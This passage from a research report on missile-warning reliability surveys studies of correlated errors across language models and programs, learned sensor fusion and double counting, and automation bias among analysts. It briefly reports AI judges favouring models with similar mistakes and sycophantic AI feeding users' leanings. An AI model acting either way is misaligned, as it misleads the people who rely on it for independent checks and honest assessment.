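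Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks by having 12 models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of instruction. After they removed programs that failed basic checks, the remaining programs had an average 88 percent chance of passing every test. Voting among five programs raised this to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible improvement.

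Using different models therefore helped considerably. Using different programming languages helped less, and changing the instructions made almost no difference. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. On ordinary inputs, the average overlap was about 2.0 standard deviations above the level expected if failures were independent, compared with 3.4 on edge cases. Part of this increase is probably because each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests, and the same correlation produces a larger deviation when there are more tests. The greater overlap is still worrying for missile warning, because a mass attack would be far outside the conditions the software routinely handles.

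Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, yet most contained the same basic mistake. Two programs can therefore share a flaw even if they rarely failed on the same test, and a new set of inputs could make them fail together much more often.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models using two public collections of multiple-choice results. For every pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

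| Collection | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

All the pairs in the Hugging Face collection and 97.5 percent of those in Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict. The agreement rate expected from random choice differs between the two collections because most Hugging Face questions offered ten possible answers, while those in Helm offered four.

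Models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more on Helm. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only collection with consistent information about it. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 5 points more than two average models on Hugging Face, and about 13 points more on Helm.

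The company effect is small compared with the agreement between models from different companies, possibly because their training data overlap. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that choosing another vendor does not secure different data, because companies train on many of the same public texts. Kim and colleagues did not measure this overlap, so their study does not show that it causes the agreement.

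Models from different companies can also be very similar. In Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. An undisclosed common origin would explain the match, but this is conjecture.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well job applicants' résumés suited various jobs. Measured against human ratings, the errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings. If a person rated an applicant too harshly, every model that rated the applicant fairly would appear to make the same error.

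### How to measure similarity

Kim and colleagues' main figures measure how often two models give the same answer on questions that both got wrong, so they don't show how often both models are wrong at once. If the only possible answers are "attack" and "no attack", two detectors that are both wrong always agree, so this measure would be 100 percent even for independent detectors. It would be more useful if the detectors also identified the type of missile, because two reports of the same type would look more convincing than two reports of different types.

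Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues developed in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, is better suited to a choice between attack and no attack. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe it as:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate would agree on 82 percent of cases, with both right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. If two models with that accuracy agreed on 91 percent, k would be 0.5. For two channels with equal error rates, k equals the pairwise error correlation, ρ, so an engineer could use it directly in the joint error formula.

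Goel and colleagues extended this measure, as CAPA, to questions with several possible answers. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is. Using it, they found that language models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

This similarity also makes models less useful for checking each other. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. All nine models that Goel and colleagues tested as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A second model reviewing a missile-warning report could likewise approve an error it would have made itself.

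Researchers disagree about whether the failures of stronger models overlap more. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, in contrast to the results of Kim and Goel. The studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues counted programs that failed the same tests, and they excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for most models. It is therefore unclear whether the failures of two highly capable models from different companies would overlap more or less than those of two weaker ones. The evidence on copies of one model is more consistent, since Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by the same model had strongly overlapping failures, even when that model was strong.

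Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for signs of shared errors in ordinary text. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' responses together. Responses with similar patterns compress better together. They corrected for length and character frequency, then compared the result with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

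Pairs of models whose text patterns differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, but the relationship was modest (average correlation −0.22). Once the researchers accounted for these patterns, differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict fewer shared errors. When the researchers chose groups of five models for their different patterns, majority voting gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than it did in equally capable groups. The method could help a buyer choose between language models, but it leaves most of the shared errors in place. It also relies on written responses, so a detector that outputs only a track and a classification would provide little to analyze.

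### Copies of one model

Several copies of one model give very little redundancy. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured how often three observers, all copies of one language model, misjudged the same teammate. The observers had to infer something hidden about the teammate, such as which convention the teammate used for giving hints in the card game Hanabi.

| Model | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Equivalent number of independent observers |
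|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.1 |

The last column, calculated from the error rates, gives the number of independent observers who would all be wrong as often as the three copies were. Claude Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but its three copies were all wrong more than half as often as GPT-5.4-mini's. Most of Claude Opus 5.5's errors were common to all three copies. People showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

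The better model was still safer, since its three copies were all wrong at the same time less often. But someone who knew only that it was 89 percent accurate, and assumed the copies' errors were independent, would have estimated a joint error rate about 60 times too low.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found something similar with numerical answers. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that called for a rough estimate. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of the same model reduced the typical error by only 1.7 percent. By their measure, which uses the variance of the errors, those 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models would be equivalent to about 1.65.

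Their data also fit Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone. On any one question, the copies' deviations from their average answer were practically unrelated. The shared error came from the questions, since on many of them every copy was wrong in the same direction. Letting the copies discuss their answers for three rounds reduced the spread between them by 93 percent, but it left the shared error unchanged and did not make the copies noticeably more accurate.

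### Wrong answer keys and hard questions

Some of the measured overlap may not be real. If an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes in established tests pass unchanged into later ones. It also found questions with duplicate options, and others whose answer depends on a convention. One of the tests with faulty keys was MMLU-Pro, which is derived from MMLU. Kim and colleagues name MMLU as the source of both their collections.

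Wrong answer keys could also make agreement appear to rise with accuracy. If 3 percent of the keys are wrong, they can explain at most 6 percent of the errors of a model marked wrong on half the questions, but up to 30 percent for a model marked wrong on 10 percent. Two accurate models would agree on those questions because both were right, and the test would count their agreement as a shared error. This may account for part of the relationship that Kim and colleagues found, though their results don't show how much.

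Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this objection on their own questions. They judged 5.5 percent of the answer keys suspect, but removing those questions changed the average shared error by only 5.3 percent, so wrong keys were not the main cause of shared error in that study. Multiple-choice tests could be more vulnerable, because a wrong key there makes models that answer correctly appear to share a mistake.

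The programming experiments are less open to this objection. If Knight and Leveson's reference program had been wrong on some case, all the correct programs would have appeared to fail on it, but no more than eight of the 27 appeared to fail on any one case. In the later experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 of the 48 programs matched the reference in every case. Ambiguity in the specification caused some of the apparent failures in that experiment, but the main mistake about circles was real.

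Hard questions, by contrast, cause real errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for some questions being harder than others, or for some wrong answers being closer to the right one. Difficulty may explain why two models both get a question wrong, but it doesn't make their agreement more trustworthy. Two missile-warning detectors that both misread a difficult scene would still give officers a false confirmation.

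It may also be hard to tell in advance which cases are difficult. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes an experiment in which models rated the difficulty of the items they classified. Depending on the model, these ratings explained 0 to 35 percent of the excess variation in errors, partly because the models rated almost every item as easy. An AI tool in a warning centre might therefore fail to alert its users to the cases where its errors were most likely to match another tool's.

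### From language tests to sensors

The experiments with programs and language models differ from missile warning in three ways. First, all the programs in an experiment received the same input. A satellite and a radar receive different data, so their errors may overlap less, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. Second, the language models were wrong far more often than any usable warning channel could be. Third, a language model learns from a wide range of text, while a detector probably learns from a much narrower set of recorded and simulated events. The narrower set could have fewer shared flaws, or it could leave the same gap in every detector.

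Measurements on image classifiers, radar detectors or systems with several sensors would be more relevant to missile warning. The image, radar and infrared experiments described earlier reported only averages, which cannot show whether two detectors fail on the same object. To calculate error consistency, researchers would have to run both detectors on the same events and record each detector's result for each event.

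The findings apply best to channels that process similar data. For the low-orbit infrared satellites, the experiments suggest that using separate algorithms from each contractor would remove some shared errors, particularly those of one unusually poor program, but many could remain. The same is true of two radars with software from different companies, and of AI tools that read the same warning reports.

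These results apply less well to a satellite and a radar, and mainly when both detect a real object and their software has to identify it. Even then, the numbers are only illustrative. If two warning channels each erred once in 1,000 cases and had the average correlation of Knight and Leveson's programs, about 0.02, they would err together about 20 times as often as independent channels would. The real correlation between an infrared detector and a radar detector could be much lower or much higher.

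## What happens to independence when a learned model fuses the sensors?

Two sensors can confirm each other only if each produces its own result. In learned fusion, a trained model combines data from several sensors into a single result, which may leave officers with nothing to compare. The combined result is often more accurate than one based on a single sensor. But the model may count the same evidence twice or depend almost entirely on one sensor, and officers could not detect either problem from the result alone.

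No public document describes a trained model that fuses infrared and radar data for American nuclear warning, so most of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, drone tracking and language models.

### Where the data come together

*Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking* (2024), a survey, distinguishes three levels of fusion. In early fusion, software combines the sensors' signals before interpreting them. In middle fusion, a network extracts features from each sensor's data, such as edges in an image or patterns in an echo, and then combines the features. In late fusion, a separate program processes each sensor's data, and the software merges only the results.

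| Level | What the software combines | What a person can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Signals | The original signals, but no verdict from either sensor alone |
| Middle | Features | The original signals, and long lists of numbers that mean little to a person |
| Late | Verdicts or tracks | Each sensor's own verdict, and whether the verdicts agree |

Most recent radar-camera research has explored middle fusion, according to the survey. Officers who doubted an alarm from a middle-fusion model would have to go back to the signals, as officers did in November 1979. That check took minutes, and it worked because the signals clearly showed no attack. The same check would be harder with a faint or ambiguous object.

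A system labeled "late fusion" may not produce a separate verdict for each sensor. *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps* (2024) describes a model that classifies drones using a thermal camera, an optical camera and a radar, a mix fairly close to that of missile warning. The paper calls this method late fusion, but the model combines features from the three sensors rather than their verdicts. A buyer would need to ask exactly what the software merges, and whether it stores and displays each sensor's result.

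### What fusion gains

According to Richter and Tom, the main benefits of fusion are that it reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails, and speeds up detection.

Combining the sensors' signals in one model could prevent a missed attack. If a satellite records a plume slightly too faint to report, and a radar records an echo slightly too weak, two separate programs would both report nothing. A model that received both signals might recognise a missile. *Early versus Late RGB-Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026) compared combining the signals first (early fusion) with processing them separately (late fusion), using visible-light and infrared images of drones. Average recall, the share of objects a detector finds, was 83 percent with early fusion and 77 percent with late fusion.

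The gain in speed is more limited. Software can match an infrared plume to a radar echo much faster than people can, but the radar still can't detect a missile below its field of view. A fusion model could produce a confident assessment before the missile rises into view, but it would be based on infrared data alone.

### Counting one report twice

Suppose the odds of an attack are one in a million before any report arrives, and each independent report of attack multiplies them by 1,000. The first report raises the odds to one in 1,000, and a second independent report makes them even. If the second report only repeats the first, the odds stay at one in 1,000, but an officer who mistook it for independent evidence would think an attack as likely as not.

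Partial dependence falls between the two. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1, the second report multiplied the odds by only about 10, which here would leave them at about one in 100. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) states the general principle that weights of evidence, the logarithms of these multipliers, add only when the observations are independent.

Fusion software can count the same evidence twice even if it receives no exact copies. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), two data streams may be correlated because they rely on the same map or prior estimate, or because one already includes measurements from the other. The computer that deletes duplicate warning messages might not recognise that a radar track already included a satellite's estimate, because the radar and satellite messages would look different.

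A fusion system may also have to combine written reports, and some language models treat copies of one report as separate evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on 80 false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6 percent of the claims when given one report and 71 percent when given three identical reports. For phi4, the share rose from 21 to 90 percent. Adding a note that all three were reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, accepted none of the claims when given the note.

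Newer models can do much better if they are told how the reports depend on each other. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models three reports from each of two sources. Each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. The prompt specified how strongly the errors of reports from the same source were correlated, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer exactly. Three matching reports from one source are worth three independent reports at a correlation of 0, about 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, and one at a correlation of 1.

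Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three exact copies of a report about as much weight as 2.9 independent reports. An instruction to use only one report from each source improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies, but made all three models' answers worse when the reports were independent. The two stronger models did worse because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence.

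A simple rule against double counting can therefore do harm, and the better approach requires knowing the correlation, which nobody has published for missile-warning channels. Knowing that two reports share a source may not be enough to prevent double counting. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that language models overweighted medical publications from the same clinical trial, even though they could identify the connection.

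### Fusing tracks when the correlation is unknown

Engineers who build conventional tracking systems have faced this problem for decades. A tracker estimates an object's position and speed, along with a variance that expresses how uncertain each estimate is. If two estimates are independent, the variance of the combined estimate, P, follows from the two separate variances:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Two independent estimates, each with a variance of 1, combine into one with a variance of 0.5. But if the second estimate is a copy of the first, the true variance is still 1. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two trackers that keep sending each other their estimates and fusing them as if they were independent. Their stated uncertainty falls with every exchange, although neither has made a new measurement.

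Covariance intersection avoids this error by weighting the two terms so that the weights add up to 1:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

The software chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that minimizes the resulting uncertainty. For two estimates with a variance of 1, the result is 1 whatever the weight, so the second estimate does not reduce the calculated uncertainty. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains that the method never understates the uncertainty, however strongly the errors are correlated, provided that neither original estimate understates its own. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) proves that no other method gives a tighter guarantee for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a better method may exist.

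Covariance intersection is most useful when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one sensor has a variance of 1 from north to south and 9 from east to west, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, which is much better overall than either sensor alone. If the errors were known to be independent, the variance would be 0.9. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes this kind of gap as a result of not knowing the correlation, and as a reason to measure it.

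Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three fusion methods on simulated tracking errors in *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems*. They increased the correlation between the errors without changing the accuracy of each track. Fusion that assumed independence became increasingly overconfident, while covariance intersection remained conservative. The third method, which used the true correlation, gave roughly accurate estimates of its uncertainty.

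Covariance intersection can keep a warning system from underestimating the error in an object's estimated position, but it doesn't address whether the object is a missile. In the earlier example of an unfamiliar space rocket, it could combine the infrared and radar tracks correctly, and both detectors would still misidentify the rocket.

A comparable rule for odds would average the logarithms of the two multipliers instead of adding them. Two reports that each multiply the odds by 1,000 would then together multiply them by only 1,000. This is correct if the second report repeats the first, but if the reports are independent, it ignores the evidence the second one adds. Officers can't always assume that the reports are fully correlated, because dual phenomenology has value only if the second sensor adds evidence.

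### Do trained models allow for dependence?

Some trained models account for dependence between their inputs, but many standard ones do not. In *Aggregation of Dependent Expert Distributions in Multimodal Variational Autoencoders*, Mancisidor, Jenssen and colleagues (2025) examined a family of models that form a separate estimate from each kind of input and then merge the estimates. The two most common ways of merging them assume that the estimates are independent.

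They illustrate the problem with two estimates that have variances of 3 and 1 and an error correlation of 0.6. Assuming independence gives a combined variance of 0.75. Including the correlation raises it to almost exactly 1, so the weaker estimate adds practically nothing. Their own method chooses the correlation by trying five values from 0 to 0.8 and keeping the one that works best. *DIFNet* (2025) instead presents a network that learns from data how to weight several sensors when the correlation between their noise is unknown.

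These methods learn the dependence from examples, whereas covariance intersection allows for any possible correlation. A learned weight should work well if future errors resemble those in the training data, but it is much less reliable for a rare shared error. If all the simulated training data came from one threat library, the fusion model could not learn that an object missing from that library makes both the infrared and radar data misleading. This is an inference, but it applies to any method that estimates dependence from the same incomplete data.

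### Models that depend on one sensor

A model that receives data from two sensors may make little use of one of them. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared self-driving models that combine data from cameras and lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. Six of the models scored between 67 and 71 out of 100 at finding and classifying objects when both sensors worked. All six scored between 54 and 62 without the cameras, and close to zero without lidar.

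A model that used only cameras scored 35 on the same test, so the images contained plenty of useful information. The fusion models had learned to use it only in combination with lidar. If a warning model depended on infrared data in this way, a false infrared detection might lead it to report an attack with high confidence even though the radar had detected nothing. The driving experiment doesn't test that case directly, because the researchers removed a sensor's data instead of adding a false object.

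Fusing corrupted sensor data can give poorer results than using one sound sensor alone. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports drops of 5 to 16 percentage points in some leading models. An attacker can also target the sensor to which a system is most sensitive. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that one system was much more sensitive to attacks on its camera than on its radar.

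The model's stated confidence may not reveal the problem. *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that classifiers with several inputs could become more confident when one input was corrupted. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) found that corrupting the text, video and audio given to four models raised the share of their wrong answers marked as highly confident from 17 to 32 percent.

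Engineers can reduce this dependence. Park and colleagues built a model with three decoders, the parts that turn features into detections. One used camera data, one used lidar data and one used both. They trained the part that chooses between decoders on examples with a sensor removed at random. The model scored 71 with both sensors and still scored 43 without lidar, and the added robustness did not reduce its ordinary accuracy.

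Separate decoders alone were not enough. When Park and colleagues accepted the most confident decoder's answer, the score with both sensors working fell to 33, because the same confidence level meant different things for different decoders. Officers would have the same difficulty comparing an infrared detector's 90 percent confidence with a radar detector's 70 percent, unless someone had checked both figures against real outcomes.

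### Chinese research on fusion

China has the equipment for dual phenomenology, which means requiring two kinds of sensor to agree before a nuclear launch. In April 2026, Richter and Tom examined Chinese military writing and found few signs that China's forces have this requirement.

Richter and Tom found considerable interest in sensor fusion. Researchers linked to the Korla Missile Test Complex in Xinjiang proposed combining data from several sensors to make missile detection faster and more automatic. Two other studies, from 2017 and 2018, used neural networks to combine a missile's measured characteristics into one output. Richter and Tom argue that a fused output can make it harder to trace a detection back to the sensor that made it. If officers can't trace it, they can't tell whether two kinds of sensor agree.

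A 2021 article in the Chinese military's official newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. But most of the remedies that Richter and Tom found in Chinese writing were technical, such as better ways to suppress false infrared detections. They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. Unlike American military analysts, the Chinese writers worried mainly about failing to detect an attack. That priority would favour fusion, which can pick up signals too weak for either sensor to detect alone.

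The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the article's summary suggests. Richter and Tom write in the summary that China's posture "likely lacks" dual phenomenology safeguards, but concede in the conclusion that this is difficult to assess with high confidence. Research papers show what engineers are studying, not what a warning centre uses, and China would have good reason to keep its launch procedures secret. Richter and Tom also accept that fusing data doesn't rule out a two-sensor requirement.

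### The Pentagon's request for a fusion engine

The United States is also pursuing fusion. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, invited companies to propose AI software that combines data on space and missile threats. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, set a deadline of 24 September 2026. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes it as one of several efforts to use AI in missile defence, where operators have little time to decide how to use scarce interceptors.

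DIU wants the software to fuse live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. Results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software must produce displays for people and a direct feed for other machines. Its alerts may go to an analyst who makes the decision, to a person who supervises an automated process, or to a fully automated process.

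The request shows what the Pentagon expects of a fusion system, though it doesn't mention nuclear warning and nothing in it shows that NORAD would use the software. DIU requires transparent reasoning, confidence scores and data provenance, a record of where the data came from. Companies must also document their models and training data so that the government can evaluate them. These requirements address part of the concern about fused verdicts, since provenance could show an officer which sensors contributed to an alert.

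But provenance would not show how much each sensor affected the verdict. An alert might list both a satellite and a radar as sources even if the model would have reached the same verdict without the radar. DIU does not ask for a separate verdict from each sensor or an estimate of how correlated the sources' errors are. It does ask for "high-confidence notifications" when data are degraded, but the experiments with corrupted inputs suggest that confidence scores are especially unreliable in those conditions.

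DIU also wants the software to update its models of weapons' performance continuously. This would help it recognise new missiles sooner, but one faulty update could affect the data from several sensors.

### When fusion and dual phenomenology can coexist

Richter and Tom suggest two technical signs that a country has kept dual phenomenology alongside fusion. Officers would treat the fused assessment as advice, not as the basis for nuclear use, and the country would have separate algorithms that each assess data from one type of sensor. Both are possible with current technology. A warning centre can run a fusion model to find faint missiles while separate infrared and radar detectors produce their own assessments from the same signals.

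The separate infrared and radar verdicts count as confirmation only if the fused result does not feed back into them. A satellite could still direct a radar to the right part of the sky, as long as the radar's software evaluated the echo without using the satellite's classification. Officers would also have to avoid counting the fused verdict as a third source. If the infrared detector, the radar detector and the fusion model all report an attack, there are at most two independent reports, because the fusion model uses the same data as the other two.

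The hardest case is when the fusion model reports an attack with high confidence while the radar detector reports nothing. If officers are allowed to act on the fused verdict alone, they no longer require two kinds of sensor to agree, even if both verdicts are on the screen. If they must wait for the radar, they may miss a faint missile that only fusion could detect. Acting on the fused verdict alone could make sense for theatre warning, where a false alarm sends troops to shelter. For a nuclear attack assessment, officers could use it as a reason to look more closely, but should not count it as confirmation from a second sensor.

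## Are analysts an independent check when they use the same AI?

Analysts who use the same AI tool are only partly independent, even if they work at different sites and judge each warning separately. Each may defer to the tool and so repeat its errors. The tool may also give them all the same wrong summary, so that even sceptical analysts start from the same false facts. A warning centre with separate infrared and radar detectors could still lose much of the benefit of having both if every analyst read the detectors' output through one language model.

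No government has published a test of whether missile-warning crews are an independent check when they use the same AI. The evidence comes from survey experiments, medicine, forecasting and an intelligence failure in 2026.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. In missile warning, the first could lead to a missed attack and the second to a false alarm.

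More accurate tools can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A warning tool that was nearly always right would give its users little practice in catching its mistakes.

In 2003, two accidents with American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the automated systems that track and identify aircraft, and partly to an established practice of leaving the Patriot on its automated settings.

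People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject advice they should have taken. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. So telling analysts to distrust their tools would not be a safe remedy.

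### Experiments with military tasks

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft. After giving a first answer, participants received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject the algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' reliance on advice also depended on how difficult the task was, how much they trusted AI in general, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

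In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, which suggests that military education and training with AI can help reduce it.

But the cadets differed from the public in other ways. They took the survey about two years or more after the public did, when people in general were more familiar with AI. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited volunteered to take part. None of them faced a real attack warning with minutes to decide.

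Both experiments also recorded a first answer that participants gave without help. An analyst who sees the tool's assessment before looking at the data never forms such an answer, so neither the analyst nor a supervisor can tell how much the tool contributed to the analyst's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours combining independent human and AI judgements over giving people AI advice.

### Why sensible reliance can still reduce independence

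Neither experiment measured whether two people who received the same advice made the same errors. Even if analysts trust a tool only as much as its accuracy warrants, they can still all make the same error whenever the tool is wrong.

Suppose two analysts each mistake a false track for a real one in 10 percent of cases, and their errors are independent. They then start using the same AI tool, which makes this mistake in 1 percent of cases. Each analyst adopts the tool's answer 80 percent of the time and otherwise judges alone. The table also assumes that the analysts hardly ever miss a real attack.

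| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst wrong | 10% | 2.8% |
| Both analysts wrong | 1% | 0.71% |
| Both wrong if their errors were independent | 1% | 0.08% |
| Factor by which the first analyst's report multiplies the odds of an attack | 10 | 36 |
| Factor by which the second analyst's agreement multiplies them again | 10 | 4 |

With the tool, each analyst makes far fewer errors, and the two are wrong together slightly less often. But the second analyst's agreement is now much weaker evidence of an attack, because about 94 percent of their joint errors occur when the tool is wrong. An officer who treated the two as independent would overestimate the odds of an attack by a factor of about nine.

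If both analysts always adopted the tool's answer, each would be wrong in only 1 percent of cases, but they would always be wrong together. They would both be wrong as often as they were without the tool, and the second analyst would never catch the first's mistakes. These figures are invented, but they show how a tool can make every analyst more accurate while making a second opinion much less useful.

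### Does shared advice make people's errors more alike?

An experiment in cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), found the opposite. Participants had AI help only while they practised, only while they made diagnoses, at both stages or at neither. The researchers scored how similar the errors were within each group.

| AI help | Score for shared errors |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1 |
| During training only | 41.3 |
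| During diagnosis only | 25.7 |
| During both | 21.2 |

Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests an explanation. People share errors even without AI, because some cases are hard for everyone. Participants without AI were right 67.8 percent of the time on average. A majority vote raised this to 70.5 percent, short of the 75.6 percent expected if their errors had been independent. If the AI was right about many of the hard cases, its advice would have reduced these shared errors.

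The worked example leaves out this benefit because it assumes the unaided analysts err independently. In a real warning centre, a tool that correctly identified sunlit clouds could remove an error that several tired analysts might have shared. But the average score for shared errors can improve even if people are more often wrong together on the few cases the AI gets wrong, and missile warning depends heavily on such rare cases.

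*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment that examined choices instead of errors, found that AI advice made people's choices converge. This happened even though sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they already believe, should push people with different views further apart. Choices converged more on tasks where the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments, and when it supplied more objective facts. Some of this convergence is probably useful, since people with better information should agree more, but if the facts are wrong, they would agree on the wrong answer.

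In the experiment, the AI was also more likely to mention a consideration when it favoured the user's initial leaning. In a crisis, most analysts may lean towards believing that an attack is under way. A sycophantic tool would then give each of them more reasons to believe it, and sycophancy would no longer keep their judgements different. This is an inference, as the experiment did not involve crises.

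Beaumaster and Schrater analysed the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people forecast world events. Forecasters who had received the same randomly assigned training were wrong together no more often than those with different training, after allowing for question difficulty and each person's accuracy. But forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as those on different teams. For groups of three, the figure was 1.21.

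These increases are small compared with those found in copies of one model. The teams may also have attracted people who already thought alike. Still, the result suggests that a shared display or summary threatens analysts' independence more than a shared training course does.

Consulting several AI tools may not give analysts an independent check. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that several advisers improve decisions most when their advice is independent, and that pressure to conform can let the majority view dominate. If three tools make the same mistake, they could persuade an analyst more than one tool would, while adding little evidence.

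### The 2026 forecasting study

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether language models make similar forecasting errors and whether people have taken on those errors. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors (the forecast probability minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0) had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models. The correlations were just as high after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

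Spiro's conclusion that the models work as "a single oracle with noise" is too strong, because part of the correlation is unavoidable. If two forecasters reasonably gave every question a 50 percent chance, both would be 50 points too high when the answer was no and 50 points too low when it was yes, so their errors would always match. The average correlation of 0.77 therefore can't be used in the joint error formula for warning channels, which compares errors given whether an attack is really happening. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but took the human figures from other research instead of measuring them on the same questions.

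The results for people are evidence against the simple fear that everyone's errors will come to match the AI's. Spiro studied 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. For each question, he compared the combined human forecast from before November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The human forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but they had also moved towards the correct answers, as one would expect when new information arrives. After Spiro adjusted for this, the models' remaining influence was small and not statistically significant.

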